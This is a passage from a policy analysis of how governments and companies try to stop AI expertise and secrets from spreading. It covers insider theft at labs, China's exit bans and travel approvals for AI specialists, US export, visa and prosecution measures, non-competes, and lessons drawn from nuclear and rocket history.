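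Short algorithmic ideas are the hardest to protect. A researcher can remember that a certain change to the training process worked, and no monitoring software can detect that memory. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher 2026) cites an estimate that developing about half of the innovations used in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 took less computing capacity than eight H100 chips provide. A rival with few chips could therefore test many such ideas. But many ideas work in small experiments and fail in large ones, so a departing researcher's most useful knowledge may be which ideas worked in large, expensive experiments. Former ASML engineers gave the Shenzhen project similar knowledge about which approaches had failed.

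The value of an idea can be expressed in time. If the efficiency of AI methods rises sixfold a year, an idea that doubles efficiency is worth

ln 2 / ln 6 ≈ 0.39 years

or between four and five months of progress. A rival that would have found the same idea within a month gains much less.

Theft is also easier to distinguish from an ordinary job change when an employee takes files rather than ideas. In August 2025 xAI sued a former engineer, Xuechen Li, alleging that he had copied confidential files about its Grok models before leaving for a job at OpenAI. If Li had taken only what he remembered, xAI would have found it much harder to show that he had done anything wrong. No foreign state was involved, and American companies may well lose more secrets to one another than to China.

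### How well companies are protected

In RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), Nevo, Lahav and colleagues describe five levels of security. The first should stop amateurs, the third should stop criminal groups and most insiders, and the fifth should withstand the highest-priority operations of the most capable states. They conclude that protection against those states would take much more investment over several years. Among other measures, they recommend storing the weights in fewer places and giving fewer people access to them.

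Companies have adopted some of these measures. In May 2025 Anthropic said it had more than 100 security controls, including limits on how fast data can leave its systems and a rule that two people must authorize access to weights. But its policy at the time did not promise to stop sophisticated insiders who already worked with the systems that handle the weights, and those are the people who could do the most damage. Outsiders can't easily check how well companies' defenses work because companies publish few details, partly to avoid helping thieves.

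Government help may be lagging too. In July 2026, former officials told the House Intelligence Committee that American agencies had not kept pace with China's efforts to steal technology (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress*).

Limits on access are probably the most reliable safeguard against insider theft, because they don't depend on predicting who will steal. Ding worked mainly on software for GPUs, the general-purpose AI chips that Google buys from another company, yet he also took detailed documents about TPUs. Narrower access might have kept some of those documents from him, but it would also have slowed honest engineers who solve problems across both systems.

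Vetting would have done less, since Ding joined Google three years before he started copying files and nothing in the public record suggests that a background check in 2019 would have found a problem. Some security agencies screen staff with polygraphs, but Scher notes that scientists have not established their reliability. Periodic checks for undisclosed jobs and companies would have had a better chance of catching Ding, who later promoted his startup at a conference.

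Before an employee leaves, companies can also check recent file transfers, recover devices and hold an interview. Google recovered Ding's laptop before his last day, but the files were already in his personal account and on his own computer. Such checks would work better if companies started them when they first had reason to suspect someone.

The colleague who scanned Ding's badge may have thought it was a harmless favor. Staff are more likely to report something odd if they know why it matters and trust the company not to punish them. FDO apparently punished Veerman for his warnings about Khan. Scher suggests strong incentives for whistleblowers who report secret AI projects under an international agreement, and points to an American financial regulator that pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties it collects. An AI company could offer smaller rewards, though paying employees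 to inform on each other might damage the trust research teams depend on.

### The thefts nobody knows about

There are no public figures on how often insiders steal from AI companies. Ding was fairly easy to catch because he appeared in public as the head of a rival company and then uploaded more files from China. An insider who took less and kept quiet might never have been discovered. Companies also have reasons to hide a theft, since disclosing it could alarm customers and investors.

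No one has been publicly convicted of stealing a frontier model's weights, but that is only weak evidence that nobody has done it. Historians did not publicly identify one of the Soviet spies at Los Alamos until more than 70 years after the war. Which cases reach court also depends on whom investigators watch. If they mostly watch Chinese engineers, most of the thieves they find will be Chinese, whatever the true proportion is.

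### Suspicion by nationality

If companies respond to Ding's case by watching their Chinese employees more closely, nearly all the people they suspect will be innocent, because thieves are rare in any group. The argument for watching them anyway is that China's government wants the technology and recruits people abroad through its talent programs.

Suppose a company has 5,000 employees, 1,000 of whom are Chinese, and that five employees will steal secrets. That rate, one in a thousand, is many times the known share of spies on the Manhattan Project. Suppose also that four of the five thieves are Chinese, which favors the case for suspecting Chinese employees. If the company watches all its Chinese employees, it will treat 996 innocent people as suspects to watch four thieves, and it will still miss the fifth.

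Insiders with other motives would be easy to overlook. Fuchs was a British citizen who spied out of communist conviction, and Hall was an American. King & Spalding's *U.S. Sanctions Foreign Companies and Executive for Brokering Trade Secrets* (2026) describes the State Department's first use of the same sanctions law, in February 2026, against a Russian broker of stolen trade secrets. Peter Williams, an Australian executive motivated by money, had sold the broker an American defense contractor's hacking tools. The Jerusalem Post's *Israeli citizen sentenced after pleading guilty in US trade secret case* covers an Israeli working in Arizona who joined a conspiracy to steal chip designs.

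Broad suspicion can also drive away people a company needs, as it drove Qian out of the United States. Critics said the Justice Department's China Initiative had a similar effect. A company can avoid much of this harm by basing its checks on employees' access and behavior. Ding uploaded confidential files to a personal account, hid two outside jobs and had a colleague scan his badge while he was abroad. Any of these acts would be a good reason to investigate an employee of any nationality.

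## Restrictions on where AI specialists may work and travel

A company can limit what its staff take with them while it employs them, but it has less control over where they go afterward. Governments have more, and both China and the United States use it. A government can forbid specialists to leave, forbid them to help a rival, or refuse them entry. Companies mostly try to keep people by paying them, though some contracts also set a waiting period before staff can join a competitor.

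### Travel approval in China

In May 2026, Bloomberg's *China said to expand travel curbs to top AI talent* reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that Chinese agencies had begun requiring some AI specialists at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, to get approval before traveling abroad. The sources said those affected included startup founders, researchers and executives, and that officials chose people for their importance to the country, not just their rank or employer.

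China has long restricted travel by nuclear scientists, prominent academics and managers of state-owned companies, but extending these restrictions to private firms is unusual. Some AI engineers already had to report their trips, though they did not necessarily need permission. The Next Web's *China extends AI travel curbs from DeepSeek to other private firms* reports that companies were asking top researchers to hand over their passports.

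On September 28, Bloomberg reported that the spouses and children of some AI and chip executives now also needed permission to travel, even for short trips. It was unclear whether this applied to the relatives of everyone on the list. Officials have not explained why they included families, but an executive whose children are in Beijing has a strong reason to return from a conference in California.

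Nobody outside the government seems to know how many people are on the list. The legal basis for the approval system is also unclear, because the exit rules China published in July do not create such a system.

### What the exit rules say

The State Council, China's cabinet, issued the rules on July 31, and they took effect on September 15. Article 4 gives three grounds for stopping a Chinese citizen from leaving, according to the translation in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026).

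| Ground | Who decides | Length of ban |
|---|---|---|
| Detention for obtaining travel documents by fraud or crossing the border illegally | Immigration authorities | 6 months to 3 years after the penalty ends |
| Illegal acts abroad that endanger national security and interests | A State Council department, or the person's home province after an embassy or similar body verifies the facts | 6 months to 3 years after returning to China |
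| Breaking export control, technology trade or other regulations in ways that may endanger industrial or technological security | The commerce ministry and other State Council departments | Not stated |

The provision on technology matters most for AI and is also the loosest. It sets no time limit and does not mention a prior penalty or court judgment. A department only has to decide that someone broke a rule and that the breach "may endanger" security.

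The new rules do still require a breach. *841 号令深度解读* (Song and Guan, 2026), by two lawyers at the Chinese firm Han Kun, explains that the rules add no general approval requirement and that officials cannot bar people from leaving merely because of their job or employer. But a 2012 law already let government departments stop anyone who might endanger national security and interests from leaving, so officials may not need the new rules to stop an engineer. An employer can also prevent an engineer from leaving by keeping their passport, in which case there is no official decision to appeal.

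Article 6 normally requires the authorities to tell people in writing why they cannot leave and how to challenge the decision. The authorities can withhold this notice if giving it might affect national security or a criminal investigation, an exception that could cover many cases involving AI. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) reports that people under exit bans often find out only when they try to travel. It also cites the rights group Safeguard Defenders, which counted about 136,000 court verdicts imposing exit bans in 2025, ten times as many as five years earlier. The count covers court cases of every kind, so it is weak evidence about AI researchers, but it shows how routine exit bans have become.

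The government says it introduced the rules because some citizens had gone abroad and illegally transferred technology there (Zhitongcaijing, 2026). The state-run Global Times called the rules a refinement of existing ones and accused foreign media of exaggerating. The political scientist Chong Ja Ian told AFP that the terms "can be vaguely defined and easily adjusted," and that outsiders will understand the rules only once officials apply them (*China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'*, 2026).

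Companies may restrict travel more than the rules require. Song and Guan advise technology firms to classify their core technical staff and check the export rules before those staff travel. They say the checks should cover laptops, cloud storage, remote access and even what someone might explain in conversation. A cautious manager could easily decide it is safer to keep an engineer at home.

### Meta's purchase of Manus

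Manus, an AI agent company founded in China, closed its Chinese offices in the summer of 2025 and moved to Singapore. Meta bought it that December for about $2 billion. Manus's software ran on top of Western models, according to Crellin (2026) in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus*, and the company did not train its own. So the deal mainly gave Meta a product and the team that had built it.

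China's commerce ministry opened an investigation in January 2026. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reports that in March officials called the chief executive, Xiao Hong, and the chief scientist, Ji Yichao, to Beijing for meetings and then barred them from leaving. On April 27 the National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, ordered the parties to undo the deal. O'Melveny's *China Unwinds Meta's Acquisition of Manus* (2026) notes that the order was one sentence long and gave no reasons. It was the first time China had used its security review of foreign investment to undo a completed deal.

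The exit bans did not stop Manus's former employees from working at Meta's Singapore office while their founders were stuck in China. But the bans probably gave Chinese officials leverage, because Xiao and Ji were within their reach. Meta and Manus's parent company were both outside China, which limited what officials could do to them directly. In August, 信報's *中國傳計劃解除對Manus創辦人旅行禁令* relayed a Financial Times report that China planned to lift the bans as the separation from Meta went ahead, and that Xiao had told staff he would soon return to Singapore. By early September Manus was independent again under its founding team, according to TechNode's *Manus resumes independent operations after Meta deal collapses* (2026).

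The Japanese export control body CISTEC points out that the new exit rules give a clear legal basis for bans like the one on Xiao. Founders who have moved their companies abroad have now seen that accepting an invitation to a meeting in Beijing can lead to an exit ban.

### Will keeping people in help China?

The best argument for exit controls is that they restrict the movement of knowledge in people's heads, which customs inspections can't detect. If a few hundred people understand how to train a leading model, keeping them in the country makes it much harder for a foreign company to hire them. It also reduces the chance that they will reveal a secret at a conference abroad or that a foreign intelligence service will approach them there.

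But these specialists also learn from the people they meet abroad. Several weapons programs depended on staff who had trained in foreign laboratories, and many of DeepSeek's core researchers have worked outside China. If China stops them from traveling freely, it will protect what they know now but make it harder for them to keep up with researchers elsewhere.

The restrictions also give young engineers a reason to leave early. Bloomberg warns that those with global ambitions may have to choose between staying home and going abroad earlier in their careers. An engineer of 24 is unlikely to be on any list, but by 30, after a few successful projects, might need permission for a vacation. The most ambitious have the most to lose by waiting, so China could keep its present experts but lose some future ones.

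The ban for illegal acts abroad could have a similar effect on Chinese people who already work overseas. It starts on the day they return, so anyone who fears officials might object to their work can avoid the ban by staying abroad. China has benefited a great deal from scientists who came home, and this rule makes returning riskier.

The restrictions severely harm the people they affect, most of whom have done nothing wrong. Some are specialists' relatives who have never worked in technology. Qian Xuesen's confinement in the United States ended after five years, but the Chinese rules do not guarantee that a technology ban will ever end.

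### The American rule on helping Chinese chipmakers

The United States restricts whom its AI specialists can help, but not where they can travel. In October 2022 the Commerce Department barred "US persons" from supporting the development or production of advanced chips in China without a license. The term covers citizens and permanent residents wherever they live, as well as foreigners inside the United States. K&L Gates' *US Government Imposes Significant New Export Controls* (2022) explains that the rule applies even if the work involves no American product or technology. Earlier restrictions of this kind had covered only weapons of mass destruction.

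Companies responded immediately. ASML told its American staff to stop dealing with Chinese customers, and the Chinese toolmaker Naura told its American employees to stop work on research projects, according to Fortune (2022). Applied Materials, KLA and Lam Research, the main American toolmakers, began pulling people out of YMTC, China's leading producer of memory chips (Bloomberg's *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China's Yangtze Memory After Biden Ban*). YMTC itself asked Americans in core technical posts to leave, though it was unclear how many this affected (TelecomLead's *China's YMTC asks US employees to leave due to chip export restrictions*).

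Many of these people were Chinese Americans who had gone back to build careers in China. An executive quoted by Sixth Tone said they held key technical positions at several chip companies. According to Fudzilla, a senior YMTC engineer told the Financial Times that some had been vital to the company's advances in memory chips. TechSpot's *The US is allowing some Americans to continue working* mentions reports that some left the industry and that others faced giving up their American citizenship to stay in it.

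The US government soon narrowed the rule in practice by clarifying which activities needed a license, and in October 2023 it exempted most Americans working for companies based in the United States or allied countries. Americans working for Chinese chipmakers still had to stop or get a license.

The rule probably caused more disruption in a week than a visa policy could in years, because it removed experienced people in the middle of projects. It is harder to tell how long the disruption lasted. YMTC was still releasing denser memory chips in 2025, and it lost access to American equipment and American staff at about the same time, so nobody can separate the two effects. The rule also works only once on each person, because it no longer applies to an engineer who gives up American citizenship and stays in China.

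Forbidding people to help a rival is still milder than forbidding them to leave. The engineers could travel, change employers and learn in advance what the law prohibited. But the rule punished people for a career choice that had been legal when they made it, and it mostly affected one ethnic group.

The 2022 rule covered chips and supercomputers, not writing AI software. A bill that Senator Josh Hawley introduced in January 2025, the Decoupling America's Artificial Intelligence Capabilities from China Act, would go much further and prohibit Americans from advancing AI capabilities in China. It went to a Senate committee and will lapse when this Congress ends in January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first. The bill could prohibit ordinary academic collaboration as well as work for Chinese AI companies. Because many Chinese labs publish their methods, American researchers would also lose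 some useful contacts.

### Deemed exports

American law also restricts what foreigners can learn inside the United States. If a company releases controlled technology or source code to a foreign employee in California, the law treats this as an export to the employee's country, known as a deemed export. Showing someone a drawing or explaining a process aloud can count as a release. The company needs a license if it would need one to send the same information to that country. Permanent residents and people with asylum are exempt.

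This rule makes sense because without it, a company would need a license to email a design to Beijing but could freely teach it to a visiting engineer flying there the next day.

The rule has two large exemptions: published information and fundamental research, which is research in science, engineering or mathematics whose results the researchers intend to publish without restrictions. A Chinese doctoral student can therefore work on new training methods at an American university without a license. The exemptions protect academic research, but they also let a lab post a method online without a license, even though it might need one to explain the same method privately to an employee.

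The rule also covers only technology on the government's control lists, which have mostly left out the ordinary methods of training language models. Even the chip controls of October 2022 exempted deemed exports from their new license requirements for advanced AI chips, so American chip designers did not have to seek new licenses for Chinese engineers already on their staff. The government evidently considered the industry's need for these engineers more important than withholding the technology from them.

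If officials extended the rule to frontier AI methods, companies would have to separate staff by nationality or wait for licenses before letting new colleagues see the code. This might protect some secrets, but licensing depends on citizenship, and an employee who becomes a permanent resident can then take the same knowledge to any employer.

### Visas

Refusing a foreign researcher a visa keeps them from learning at an American lab, but also deprives the lab of their knowledge. Since 2020, a presidential proclamation has barred Chinese graduate students and researchers from entering the United States if they have links to institutions that support China's policy of using civilian technology for the military. In May 2025 the State Department said it would "aggressively" revoke Chinese students' visas, but that August President Trump said the country would welcome 600,000 Chinese students.

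In September 2025 Trump also ordered employers to pay $100,000 for each new H-1B petition to bring a skilled worker from abroad. A petition had previously cost a few thousand dollars. The order was to last 12 months unless he extended it. The fee was meant to protect American workers, but it also favored the richest AI companies, because a company that pays top researchers millions of dollars could easily afford it, while a startup or a university might not be able to.

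The main problem with refusing entry is that most of the people turned away would have stayed. Corrigan, Dunham and Zwetsloot found in *The Long-Term Stay Rates of International STEM PhD Graduates* (2022) that about 90 percent of Chinese citizens who earned science and engineering doctorates at American universities between 2000 and 2015 were still living in the United States in early 2017. At that rate, the United States would lose nine long-term residents for every student it prevented from taking new skills home. The rate may have fallen since, and students from military universities are presumably more likely to return to China, so narrow exclusions are easier to defend than broad ones.

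Students who are refused visas can also study elsewhere. Britain, Canada and Singapore have good AI departments, and DeepSeek's largely home-trained staff suggest that China does too. Refusing a visa to a foreign scientist now withholds much less than it did in the 1950s.

### The China Initiative

The United States also tried prosecution. The Justice Department started the China Initiative in November 2018 to counter economic espionage and ended it in February 2022. MIT Technology Review's investigation (2021) found 77 cases with about 150 defendants, nearly 90 percent of them of Chinese heritage. Only about a quarter of the defendants had been convicted. Some of the others were in China, where American courts could not reach them, so the low conviction rate doesn't prove that most of the charges were baseless. But only 19 of the cases involved charges under the Economic Espionage Act. The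 program had increasingly pursued academics for failing to disclose Chinese funding or affiliations, and several of those cases failed, including one against the MIT engineer Gang Chen.

*Caught in the Crossfire* (Xie, Lin and colleagues, 2023) surveyed 1,304 faculty members of Chinese origin at American universities in the winter of 2021–22. Seventy-two percent did not feel safe as academic researchers, 61 percent had thought about leaving the United States, and 45 percent of those who had received federal grants now avoided applying for them. Worried people may have been more likely to answer, and many who had thought about leaving may never do so.

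The researchers also tracked affiliations on published papers and found that more than 1,400 scientists of Chinese origin switched from an American affiliation to a Chinese one in 2021, about 22 percent more than the year before. China was spending heavily on science at the time, and the pandemic had disrupted travel, so the China Initiative can't explain the whole increase. Still, the departures are consistent with the survey, and the initiative, which was meant to keep technology out of China, probably led some scientists to move there.

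The House of Representatives voted in September 2024 to revive the China Initiative under another name, but the Senate did not act. *Brain Scanning* (DiEuliis and Giordano, 2025) instead recommends that the government give scientists durable funding so that fewer leave, and track those who do go to China, because the specialties China recruits would reveal what its military lacks. The funding is a good idea. The tracking could produce useful intelligence, but if scientists learned that the government was mapping their movements and contacts, it might frighten the same people the China Initiative did. The essay is an opinion piece and doesn't estimate how many scientists either measure would affect.

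### Paying people to stay or to wait

Employers can pay specialists to stay without restricting their rights. Western governments tried this on a small scale with grants to Soviet weapons scientists. AI companies do the same with sums no government program could match. In 2025 Meta reportedly offered some researchers packages worth more than $100 million over several years, and OpenAI gave many of its technical staff special bonuses, some worth millions of dollars.

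AI companies give their staff valuable stock mostly to stop American rivals from hiring them, but it probably also protects against foreign recruiters. The signing bonuses that China offers chip experts could easily tempt a retired ASML engineer, but a leading AI researcher would have to give up stock worth many times as much. Pay offers less protection for less senior employees, and a raise might not have stopped Linwei Ding, who hoped to get rich from his own startup.

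High pay doesn't guarantee that staff will stay either. The venture capital firm SignalFire reported in 2025 that Anthropic had kept 80 percent of its staff over two years and Meta 64 percent. The figures mostly predate Meta's largest offers, but Meta already paid well before then.

Some companies use non-compete agreements as well as money to keep staff. These contracts forbid a former employee to join a rival for a set period. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind had used them in Britain to keep some staff away from competitors for up to a year, while still paying them. Chinese law allows non-competes of up to two years if the employer pays compensation. California, where most leading American AI companies are based, does not enforce non-competes, and the Federal Trade Commission's attempt to ban them nationwide failed in court.

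The value of a waiting period depends on how quickly knowledge becomes outdated. If AI methods become six times as efficient each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then the methods that researchers remember will be about 2.4 times (the square root of 6) less efficient than current ones after six months' leave, and six times less efficient after a year. A paid year off therefore protects specific techniques quite well. It does much less to protect a researcher's judgment about which experiments are worth running, because that judgment stays useful for longer, as Qian's skills did after his secrets were outdated.

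Researchers dislike waiting, however, and can avoid it by choosing where to work. In *Regional Disadvantage?*, Marx, Singh and Fleming (2015) studied inventors in Michigan, which began enforcing non-compete agreements in 1985 after an apparently accidental change in the law. Inventors became more likely to move to states that did not enforce them, and the effect was stronger among those whose work had more impact. China's travel controls could push people out in a similar way, although inventors in Michigan could still leave after the rule took effect.

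## What the cases share and where AI differs

Stopping specialists from moving helps only if they would have brought the receiver something it lacked. How much they brought varied widely in the cases since 1933.

| Who moved | Channel | What they carried | What the receiver already had | Slowest input | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refugee physicists, to Britain and the United States | Emigration | A key calculation, urgency, skill | American industry and money | Fissile material | Bomb in 1945 |
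| British veterans of Los Alamos, to Britain | Return home | Partial knowledge of the plutonium bomb | Good physicists, little money | Probably plutonium | Test in 1952 |
| German specialists and spies' papers, to the Soviet Union | Capture, recruitment, espionage | A bomb design, skill in making uranium metal | Strong physicists, little uranium | Plutonium | Test in 1949 |
| German rocket engineers, to the United States, the Soviet Union and France | Capture, recruitment | Experience with the V-2 | Industry and engineers | Often government commitment | Working rockets |
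| German rocket engineers, to Egypt | Paid recruitment | Experience with older rockets | Few factories or trained staff | Guidance | No usable missile |
| Qian Xuesen, to China | Deportation | Scientific judgment, leadership | Other returnees and, soon, Soviet missiles | The warhead, for a nuclear missile | Nuclear missile test in 1966 |
| Khan, to Pakistan | Return home after theft | Centrifuge designs, names of suppliers | Trained scientists, weak industry | Enriched uranium | Enough for a bomb by the mid-1980s |
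| German centrifuge specialists, to Iraq | Paid visits | Newer designs, advice | Capable engineers, too few technicians | A full enrichment plant | One prototype |
| Foreign specialist and Khan's network, to Libya | Paid recruitment, purchase | Advice, machines, documents | Very few trained staff | Staff and management | Unopened crates |
| Soviet weapons scientists after 1991 | A few recruits and lecturers | Missile and explosives expertise | Varied | Manufacturing, in North Korea | Few known departures |
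| ASML veterans, to Shenzhen | Paid recruitment | How the whole machine works | State money, weaker suppliers | Probably optics | A prototype |
| Researchers at Chinese AI labs | Mostly training at home | Published and homegrown methods | Strong universities | Advanced chips | Models months behind |
| Linwei Ding, to his own startup | Insider theft | Google files on chips and software | Very little | Unclear | Little progress, then prison |

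Specialists achieved the most where they found capable colleagues and an industry that could use their skills. The Soviet Union and China had both or developed them quickly, while Egypt and Libya had too little of either and could not make up for it by hiring foreigners. Pakistan fits this pattern least well. Its factories could not make many of the parts centrifuges needed, but Khan knew which companies sold them, and many were willing to supply Pakistan.

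New knowledge usually brought success closer only if it sped up the slowest input. The Frisch–Peierls memorandum may be an exception. It did not make uranium easier to separate, but it may have brought the first bomb forward by months because it helped persuade two governments to start, and an earlier start brings every input forward.

Receiving countries usually did best when foreigners trained local staff, who then took over. The United States instead kept its German rocket engineers together as a team and eventually put them in charge of building the moon rocket.

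Controls on people mostly came too late or caused only a delay. Egypt's missile program collapsed after the Germans left, but it was already failing by then, so it is not a clear exception.

Most of these cases are famous because they had consequences, or because somebody feared they would. Biographers rarely write about specialists who move abroad and achieve nothing. Larger samples should help reduce this selection bias.

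### Does foreign help spread the bomb?

In *Importing the Bomb*, Kroenig (2009) looked for a general effect in data on 156 countries from 1945 to 2000. He counted a country as assisted once another state had helped it design a weapon, given it a significant amount of weapons-grade material, or helped it build a plant to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Twelve countries got such help, and three of them (China, Israel and Pakistan) were among the nine that acquired the bomb in this period.

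Kroenig used a hazard model, which estimates how a factor changes the chance that a country without the bomb will acquire it in a given year. After he controlled for wealth, industry, rivalries and alliances, assistance multiplied that chance by about eight in the full sample and by about four among the 18 countries with weapons programs. Industry mattered even more. In the full sample, a country that made its own steel and could generate a lot of electricity had about 31 times the chance of a similar country without that capacity.

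Nine acquisitions are very few for a model with nine variables. For the countries with weapons programs, Kroenig's standard error implies a 95 percent confidence interval for the multiple of

e^(1.478 ± 1.96 × 0.694) ≈ 1.1 to 17

so the true effect could be tiny or enormous. Kroenig did check that the result survived when he left out China, Israel or Pakistan, and when he compared assisted countries only with similar unassisted ones. But a government that badly wants the bomb will look harder for help and also work harder at home, and neither check fully deals with that.

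Kroenig's measure also leaves out theft and scientific exchanges, so it can't show how much people contribute on their own. People and equipment often arrived together. Chinese technicians, for example, stayed in Pakistan in the 1980s until an enrichment plant was fully working.

Fuhrmann (2009), in *Spreading Temptation*, came closer to testing the movement of knowledge. Using more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000, he found that countries receiving this help were more likely to start weapons programs and to succeed, especially if they faced security threats. This held even for training scientists, which many people had considered harmless.

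*Proliferation Implications of Civil Nuclear Cooperation* (Hymans 2011) reports that Philipp Bleek's hazard models supported neither Kroenig's nor Fuhrmann's findings. In some of the models, countries that received more civilian nuclear help were less likely to get the bomb, though Bleek suspected that a missing variable explained this.

Nicholas Miller's *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017) found that countries with nuclear power programs were not significantly more likely than others to pursue nuclear weapons or, if they did pursue them, to succeed. Miller argues that this is because a power program draws scrutiny from foreign intelligence agencies and gives a country more to lose from sanctions. *Supply to Deny* similarly argues that studies of harmful assistance overshadow the ways nuclear supply has helped nonproliferation.

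These findings are partly compatible, since an agreement to train a few physicists attracts much less attention than a power station. But the results depend so much on what researchers count as help that no single estimate is very reliable. Direct help with fissile material or weapon design probably raises the odds of a bomb, while the effect of ordinary training is much less certain.

### When help slowed a program

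Montgomery, in *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, argues that help can even set a program back. His main example is Khan. Urenco had already abandoned one of the designs Khan stole, the plans were incomplete, and nobody explained the designers' choices to the Pakistanis. Pakistan gave up its plan for a simpler centrifuge to build Khan's more complicated one. Montgomery cites Kemp's estimate that this took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves.

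Khan may have slowed Pakistan down, but this comparison doesn't establish that he did. Several of the countries that succeeded in two years had much stronger industries, so Pakistan might have taken longer even with the simpler machine. It would also have had to find suppliers without Khan's list.

Yugoslavia is a better-documented case of help that backfired. Hymans chose it because, if civilian nuclear cooperation leads to bombs, it should have done so easily there. Yugoslavia's economy was modernizing rapidly, and the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries gave it reactors, equipment and training in extracting plutonium at a time when suppliers attached few conditions. In the 1950s, 440 of its scientists received specialized training abroad, and although most came home, many of the best did not.

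Hymans explains this with the economist Albert Hirschman's idea that people who are unhappy with an organization can stay loyal, complain or leave. Foreign contacts made it easier to complain and to leave. Ivan Supek, who founded the nuclear institute in Zagreb, relied on his international reputation to protect him while he campaigned against the government's nuclear plans. Six of the seven men who ran the three main institutes in the program's early years had resigned by 1961, and four had moved abroad.

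Attempts to stop people from leaving made things worse. A new director in Ljubljana would not even let the physicist Bogdan Povh attend conferences abroad. Povh had never considered emigrating, but in 1962 he went to Germany on a tourist visa and stayed.

At a meeting in 1974, a few weeks after India's first nuclear test, President Tito ordered his officials to build a bomb. By then the program no longer had the people to do it. Ivo Slaus, the acting director of the Zagreb institute, attended the meeting and left less than a month later for a research post in Washington. The project had made essentially no progress when Tito died in 1980.

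Hymans blames the program's failure mainly on bad management and only partly on foreign cooperation. The government also halved the budget in 1966, around the time it opened the borders. He exempts very large countries such as China and India, which have enough scientists to absorb the losses, so the Yugoslav case is of limited use for predicting what would happen to Chinese AI.

The case exposes a weakness in Carrigan's finding that bomb programs relied on nationals who had trained abroad. She studied only countries that built a bomb or came close, so she left out countries whose best students never came back.

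### The debate over the nuclear analogy

Whether this history is useful for AI depends partly on how similar the two technologies are. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Their main subjects are the early years of a new technology, international strategy, international institutions and domestic safety rules. The movement of specialists is not among them, but it does come up in Toby Ord's work on the Manhattan Project, where he argues that key AI ideas would leak to rivals even from a laboratory as secure as Los Alamos.

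Hatz argues that the analogy can be useful even where the technologies differ. Deterrence theory gives researchers a precise language for rivalry between AI powers. The Baruch Plan, a failed American proposal of 1946 for international control of atomic energy, is a warning against agreements that lock in one country's lead. Because governments seriously discussed such a plan, bold proposals for AI are also easier to discuss. All this is reasonable, but the standard for usefulness is low, since almost any comparison meets it if finding a mismatch counts as a lesson.

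In *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Horowitz and Kahn reject the nuclear analogy. Their best argument is that the nuclear regime works as an export cartel, which requires that others can't get the controlled goods elsewhere. They don't think this holds for chips, because people smuggle them, China may learn to make them, and better methods reduce the need for them.

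This exaggerates how easy nuclear materials were to control. The United States tried to keep uranium from the Soviet Union after the war, but Soviet prospectors soon found large deposits. Moonshot's dependence on rented chips also suggests that chips are hard to do without.

Horowitz and Kahn are more convincing when they say that the value of AI is a matter of degree, whereas a country either has the bomb or doesn't. Delaying a bomb program by six months has no further effect once the bomb is built, but an AI lab that stays six months behind is at a disadvantage the whole time.

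Hendrycks and colleagues took the opposite view in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). As Hatz describes it, they want to keep dangerous AI from rogue actors by securing chips and model weights and building technical barriers to misuse. They also expect rival powers to threaten each other's AI infrastructure to deter attempts at AI dominance.

The best argument for their nonproliferation plan is that it could keep the strongest systems from terrorists even if it doesn't stop China. Controls that only delay a large country could hold back a small group for much longer, because a small group can't spend 15 years building a chip industry. The plan is weaker against open-weight models, which anyone can download. Sastry and colleagues, whom Hatz also reviews, favor controls on chips but warn that released weights have no direct nuclear parallel and could undermine those controls.

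Woodward and Rogoyski (2026), in *Sovereign by necessity?*, compare AI with encryption instead. The United States restricted exports of strong encryption in the 1990s and had largely abandoned the restrictions by 2000. Woodward and Rogoyski argue that AI experts can weaken export controls in a similar way by moving to the countries with the best pay and computing. They cite Stanford University's AI Index, which reports that the number of AI researchers and developers moving to the United States has fallen by 89 percent since 2017.

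The claim about experts is plausible, since an engineer can take knowledge across a border without a license. But encryption is weak evidence for it. By Woodward and Rogoyski's own account, encryption spread through academic papers and open-source software, so the case mainly shows that published knowledge and copyable software are hard to control. Encryption could also run on an ordinary computer, whereas training a frontier model takes a data center. If experts move to where the computing power is, chip controls may help the United States attract them.

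### The main differences

Governments ran most of the weapons programs, but private companies employ most frontier AI researchers, compete for them and make many of their own security decisions. Khan stole from a private laboratory, however, so this difference is smaller than it looks. Governments can still intervene abruptly, too. On June 12, 2026, the US Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a license to give any foreign person access to its two most advanced models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the company could not separate foreign users from Americans quickly enough, so it switched both models off for everyone. Two weeks later, the department exempted Anthropic's foreign employees from the license requirement for one of the models.

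AI researchers also publish much more than weapons scientists could, so a rival gains less from hiring the inventor of a method that is already published. Before the war, Leo Szilard tried to persuade physicists to keep their work on fission secret, with at best limited success, according to a study by Grace that Hatz summarizes. A similar effort in AI would probably do worse because the field is much larger. Individual companies can still keep their own methods private, but a rival could learn those methods by hiring their researchers.

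The clearest difference is that anyone with access to model weights can copy them and run the copy with only chips and a few competent engineers. The recipient's skills therefore matter less than they did for weapons, at least for using a model without modifying it.

AI secrets lose their commercial value faster, too. Khan's network was still selling centrifuge designs almost 28 years after he left the Netherlands, while a stolen model may be no better than a free one within months. But a model that can help someone attack a power grid stays dangerous after a better model comes out. It also becomes cheaper to reproduce. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a model that cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2023 would cost less than ten million in 2026. Relying on nuclear history would therefore lead us to overestimate how long a secret helps a company compete, but that history is a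 closer guide to capabilities that stay dangerous.

A spy who sped up a country's bomb design might have saved it no time if the country was still waiting for plutonium. Better AI methods can make up for some missing chips, so a researcher who makes training 10 percent more efficient helps almost any lab, even one that is mainly short of chips. This makes an AI researcher more reliably useful to a rival than a bomb designer was, but it also means that a rival who fails to recruit the researcher can sometimes buy more chips instead.

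### When the expertise is in the model

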